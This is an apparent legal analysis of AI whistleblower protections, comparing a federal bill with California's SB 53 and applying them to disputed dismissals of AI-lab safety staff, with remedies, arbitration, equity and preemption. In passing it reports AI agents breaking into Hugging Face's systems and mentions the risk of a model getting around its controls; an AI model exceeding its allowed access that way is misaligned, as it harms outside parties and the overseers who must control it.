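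Employees also need protection from companies that sue them for revealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". The immunity therefore doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, which the federal bill was meant to protect.

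In the cyberattack example, the evaluator could safely give the Attorney General confidential test results to show that the company had lied about catastrophic risk, because SB 53 forbids such lies. If the company had said nothing false, the same results would show only a danger, and the evaluator would have no immunity under the 2016 act. The federal bill defines "AI violation" to include an inadequate response to danger, but this probably doesn't help the evaluator, because the bill doesn't make such a response illegal.

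### "Any lawful act"

The federal bill forbids retaliation for "any lawful act" of providing information to a permitted recipient, but it doesn't explain what makes the act lawful. SB 53 has no "lawful act" condition.

The phrase clearly excludes some conduct. An employee who breaks into a colleague's account to get evidence has probably committed a crime, and the bill would not protect the report that followed. But breaking a nondisclosure agreement should not make a report unlawful, because the bill says that no contract can waive its protection.

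Disclosures of trade secrets fall between these cases. Suppose an evaluator with proper access to a test report sends it to a Senate committee, and the report describes both a dangerous capability and the model's design. The company could argue that the evaluator broke trade-secret law, so the disclosure was not lawful and the company may fire the evaluator. The 2016 immunity would defeat that argument if the evaluator was reporting a suspected crime or other violation. An evaluator reporting only a danger would need another defense.

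A court might well side with the evaluator. Serious warnings about AI usually need technical detail, so the company's reading would remove protection from many of the reports Congress wanted to encourage. But Sarbanes-Oxley also uses the words "any lawful act", and a company could argue that Congress repeated them to exclude employees who take secrets. Until a court decides, an employee would be wise to send no more than the warning requires. Congress could settle the matter by adding an immunity for confidential reports of danger.

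### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its AI agents' break-in to Hugging Face's systems. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

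OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link this to METR or Hugging Face. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

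OpenAI has not published details, but *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that OpenAI had let in for six days after the Hugging Face incident.

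The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Each described the dismissal differently:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
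- Balesni said that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Their joint letter of 8 October says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

In the same letter they denied being The Information's source for its article on Astra. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting METR's work.

These accounts don't establish whether anyone revealed a secret. Disappearing messages may explain why OpenAI became suspicious, but they also make it harder for the researchers to prove that nobody leaked anything. Korbak's account of the reason conflicts with what OpenAI told Fortune, and he says he received nothing in writing that could settle the matter.

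#### The conversations with outsiders

Charlie Bullock of LawAI commented before most of these details were public. He said existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not say whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. The rest of this analysis applies the two texts to disputed facts, and a court could disagree with it.

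Neither measure is likely to protect the chats with Greenblatt, whatever they contained, because Redwood is not a permitted recipient. If the researchers revealed no confidential information, OpenAI's stated reason is wrong, but that alone doesn't make the chats a protected disclosure.

Korbak has a slightly better argument about METR. The federal bill protects reports to an "individual working for the employer" who appears to have authority to investigate, and it does not say that this person must be an employee. Korbak could argue that METR's investigators were working for OpenAI when they examined the incident at its request. OpenAI could reply that it brought METR in because METR was independent. The argument is not available under SB 53, which requires the colleague to be a covered employee.

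The case also shows a weakness in the closed list. Outside evaluators may understand a technical warning better than a government lawyer would, but the company decides which of them to let in and what staff may tell them. Nolan points out that AI companies are slowly inviting such groups in while OpenAI distinguishes approved from unapproved sharing. Lawmakers could add to the list organisations that accept a legal duty of confidentiality. This would be close to the independent expert body in the Right to Warn letter and would answer much of the trade-secret objection.

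#### The warnings inside the company

Employees who warn OpenAI's own managers have a much stronger claim to protection. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Their letter, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

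Constantin does not say that these employees were among the three who lost their jobs. But if one of the three gave a similar warning, the federal bill would probably protect it. The employees warned people with power to act and described a specific failure in one kind of test. The executives' answer would support a reasonable belief that the company had not responded appropriately.

SB 53 might protect such a warning too. Safety researchers are the employees most likely to be covered, though Wang's coverage would depend more on her duties. A large developer's safety framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its controls. If OpenAI had skipped monitoring that its framework promised, a covered employee could report it without necessarily having to show a catastrophic risk.

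If OpenAI dismissed the three only because of what they sent to outsiders, their earlier protected warnings would not make the dismissal illegal. They would have to show that the warnings contributed to the decision to dismiss them.

They could also have taken their concerns to the authorities. In the week of the dismissals, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 would have protected a covered employee who made a qualifying report to the Attorney General or to a federal authority such as the Federal Trade Commission.

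#### The House letter

Casar and the other lawmakers called the three dismissed researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November. They wanted to know what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including with outside groups or oversight bodies.

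If the federal bill were law, OpenAI's employees could answer some of these questions themselves. The bill protects employees who give information to "any Member of Congress", so they would not have to wait for a committee to open an investigation. The bill covers only certain kinds of information, however. An account of why OpenAI dismissed three colleagues would not qualify on its own, but evidence that the company had left dangerous models unmonitored probably would.

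## What counts as retaliation and what an employee can win

An employee who warns the right person about a reportable danger must still show that the employer punished them for the warning. Employers rarely admit this, so the outcome often depends on which side has to prove the reason for a dismissal.

The federal bill forbids any discrimination in the terms of someone's work, including dismissal and harassment. It also covers treatment after the job ends, so a company couldn't warn other developers against hiring a whistleblower who had resigned. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating but doesn't define retaliation. Under similar California laws, courts have asked whether the employer's action materially affected the person's job. A demotion would meet that test, but a manager's coldness probably wouldn't.

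### A federal claim step by step

Suppose that the federal bill has become law, and that the evaluator from the cyberattack example loses their job after warning a federal agency. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, the claim would go through these stages:

1. The evaluator complains to the Secretary of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure from section 42121(b) of title 49, which protects airline workers who report safety problems. That section gives employees 90 days to file.
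2. The Labor Department notifies the employer and investigates. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, it can order the employer to take the evaluator back while the case continues.
3. If the department has issued no final decision after 180 days, the evaluator may sue in a federal district court, unless they caused the delay in bad faith. Either side may have a jury.
4. If the evaluator wins, the employer must give the job back with the same seniority, and pay twice the lost wages with interest. It must also pay compensation that covers attorneys, expert witnesses and other costs of the case. The department or the court may add any other suitable remedy.

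An employee must complain to the department before going to court, and the 90-day limit apparently applies to that complaint. An engineer who first consults a lawyer four months after a dismissal may therefore already be too late. The time limits for the lawsuit itself are longer. An employee may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after they knew or should have known the relevant facts, and never after ten years. The drafters probably meant the later of the first two dates to apply, since otherwise the ten-year limit would have no purpose.

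### The burden of proof

Under the aviation statute, the employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, though it need not have been the main one. The employer then wins only if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report, which is a stricter standard than the usual civil test of "more likely than not".

Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator two weeks after the evaluator gave a warning, and blames missed deadlines. The company will probably lose if colleagues missed just as many deadlines and kept their jobs, but it will probably win if it had decided on the dismissal in writing a month before the warning.

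The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses the same test. The bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, an analyst, after he complained that colleagues were pressing him to slant his research. UBS said it was cutting costs. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning that the employer was hostile towards them for reporting.

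The federal bill applies aviation law's burdens of proof to complaints before the Labor Department but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, doesn't mention them in its rules for court cases. A judge might well apply them anyway, because the lawsuit continues the same complaint, but an employer could argue for a test that is harder for the employee to meet.

SB 53 avoids this problem. Section 1107.1, in the text on FindLaw, sets the same two-part test for civil actions. It also lets covered employees ask a state court for a temporary order while the case is pending, such as one restoring their job. They need only show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten colleagues into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, and the order doesn't prevent the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct.

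SB 53 lets a court award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but it doesn't provide for double back pay. Employees can still seek remedies under other state laws.

### Notices and the anonymous channel

Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can either display a notice at work and give new and remote staff an equivalent notice, or send a written notice every year and have each covered employee acknowledge it. The federal bill doesn't require a notice or an internal reporting channel.

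The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires of large developers could help an employee prove a retaliation claim, because its monthly updates and quarterly reports create a dated record that the company knew of a warning. But anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove, because an employee dismissed after an anonymous report would have to show that managers knew or suspected who made it.

### Two disputed dismissals

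Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that he pressed for safeguards on the chatbot Grok. Kim says that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, Jimmy Ba, refused to put it in place. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. When the article appeared two days after the filing, the companies had not commented and no court had ruled.

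The timing helps Kim because a jury could infer from it that Ba wanted to prevent the presentation. But xAI may be able to show that Ba had decided earlier or for another reason.

Kim also has to show that the law protected his warnings. SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job, so he probably has to rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports of lawbreaking. This may explain why his complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI could answer that Kim predicted violations but did not report any. Under the federal bill, Kim could instead argue that he reasonably believed xAI was mishandling a substantial and specific danger.

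In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues report no ruling on the dismissal and comment that almost no one can prove it was retaliation.

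The two-part test would make her task easier, since OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Much would depend on whether the male employee complained before she raised her objections, which would support the company, or only afterwards, which would look suspicious. But she would first need to show that her objections were protected. A specific warning about harm to children might qualify under the federal bill. It would be very unlikely to meet SB 53's threshold of catastrophic risk, so in California she would have to show that she had reported a breach of the law.

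### Silencing contracts and forced arbitration

Many American employers require staff to take disputes to private arbitration, which has no jury and usually leaves no public record. Under the federal bill, no contract could require whistleblowers to try arbitration or mediation before going to the Labor Department and the courts.

SB 53 doesn't mention arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act makes most arbitration agreements enforceable and overrides state laws that conflict with it, so California probably couldn't have banned such agreements by itself. A covered employee who has signed one may have to bring an SB 53 claim before an arbitrator.

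SB 53 is stricter than the federal bill about contracts that forbid reports. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The federal bill would make such a contract ineffective, but it would not penalize a company for asking every new engineer to promise never to contact the government.

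Sayidali and colleagues object that this kind of protection helps only after someone has spoken, not while an engineer is still deciding whether to call a regulator. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The report found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are.

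The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. A company can break it merely by imposing a silencing agreement, even if nobody obeys the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, and that one ended in an $18 million penalty. J.P. Morgan Securities paid that penalty over agreements with clients rather than staff.

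The SEC's record shows that a regulator can punish a company for a contract before the contract silences anyone. It is weaker evidence that penalties deter companies, since Sayidali and colleagues also say that companies keep writing such agreements. The Government Accountability Office's finding also suggests a cheaper step, a yearly notice like SB 53's. A notice should help if employees stay silent because they misunderstand the law, though it won't remove the fear of a lawsuit. Congress could add both a notice and a penalty to the federal bill.

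### Equity

Fear of losing equity may keep even a well-informed employee silent. Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares on the open market and often depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy the shares. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this gives the company great leverage over employees.

*Illustration with invented figures.* An engineer earns a salary of $400,000 and holds vested equity worth $3 million. The company fires the engineer for a protected report and cancels the equity. The engineer finds an equally well-paid job after a year and later wins under the federal bill. Leaving out interest and legal costs, the award depends on how the court treats the equity:

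| Treatment of the equity | Award |
|---|---|
| The court awards nothing for it | $0.8 million |
| The court compensates its value once | $3.8 million |
| The court treats it as back pay and doubles it | $6.8 million |

If the engineer had kept quiet, they would have received $3.4 million from the year's salary and the equity. Without an award for the equity, the engineer is $2.6 million worse off even after winning the case. Doubling back pay adds one extra year's salary for each year out of work, so the engineer would have to be unemployed for seven and a half years to make up for the lost shares.

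The bill's text gives fairly good support for compensating an employee once for cancelled equity. Cancelling equity looks like discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", and the court could award damages or order the company to restore the shares. But the bill doesn't mention equity, and Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative. They want Congress to add a sentence saying that clawing back equity is retaliation.

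That sentence might not have helped Kokotajlo. He stood to lose his equity for refusing to sign a contract, whereas the bill forbids punishment "because of" a report or help with an investigation. A company that cancelled equity over a refusal to sign could argue that the bill didn't apply. Congress would have to protect the refusal as well.

### Rewards

Neither measure pays whistleblowers a reward. The SEC's programme pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Bullock and Arnold reported in June 2025 that the programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012. That is an average of about $5 million, but a few very large awards raise the average, and the typical award is much smaller. Many whistleblowers receive nothing.

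AI law would need larger penalties to support similar rewards. The federal bill imposes no fines that a whistleblower could share. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A 30% share of that would replace only a tenth of the engineer's equity. People who report dangers that break no law would get nothing, because their reports don't lead to fines.

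### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte, who sponsors the House version of the whistleblower bill, released a much broader draft law with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the whistleblower bill among the measures the draft incorporates. But the draft protects employees and contractors only when they report violations of federal law related to AI. It does not protect them when they report dangers that break no law, and protecting those reports is the main reason for Grassley's bill.

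Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that a federal copy of state whistleblower laws adds little because those laws already protect reports of lawbreaking. This argument is stronger for employees than for contractors, whom section 1102.5 doesn't cover. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, also lists reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs among the remedies. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft has no equivalent of SB 53's staff notices or anonymous channel. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has told critics that it may be willing to strengthen the whistleblower section.

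#### Would it displace California's rules?

For three years, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. This would almost certainly include SB 53's transparency rules but not section 1102.5, because the draft exempts laws of general application.

It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive under the draft, which defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, such as training and evaluating it. A ban on punishing employees doesn't regulate how a company trains or evaluates a model. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, and the ban has a reasonable chance of surviving that test. But a developer could argue that the ban counts as regulating development because it applies only to companies that train frontier models and is part of a law about developing those models.

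Even if the ban survived, it would no longer protect covered employees who report breaches of SB 53's transparency rules, because those rules would have no force. The loss would be modest, since the draft would create similar federal duties and section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of federal law. If the ban fell, the employees who would lose most are those who warn of catastrophic risks where no law has been broken, because neither section 1102.5 nor the draft covers such warnings.

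Whistleblower groups had opposed preemption before the draft appeared. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they called it a threat to insiders at AI companies and to the state safeguards that insiders had helped win.

#### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they argue that one national standard would spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no whistleblower section.

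The summary names SB 53 as a target of preemption, but the bill overrides only state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes transparency as disclosure "by a developer", which doesn't naturally include an employee's report. SB 53's ban on retaliation would therefore be more likely to survive than under the earlier draft. But this preemption would never expire, which Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to.

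The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.
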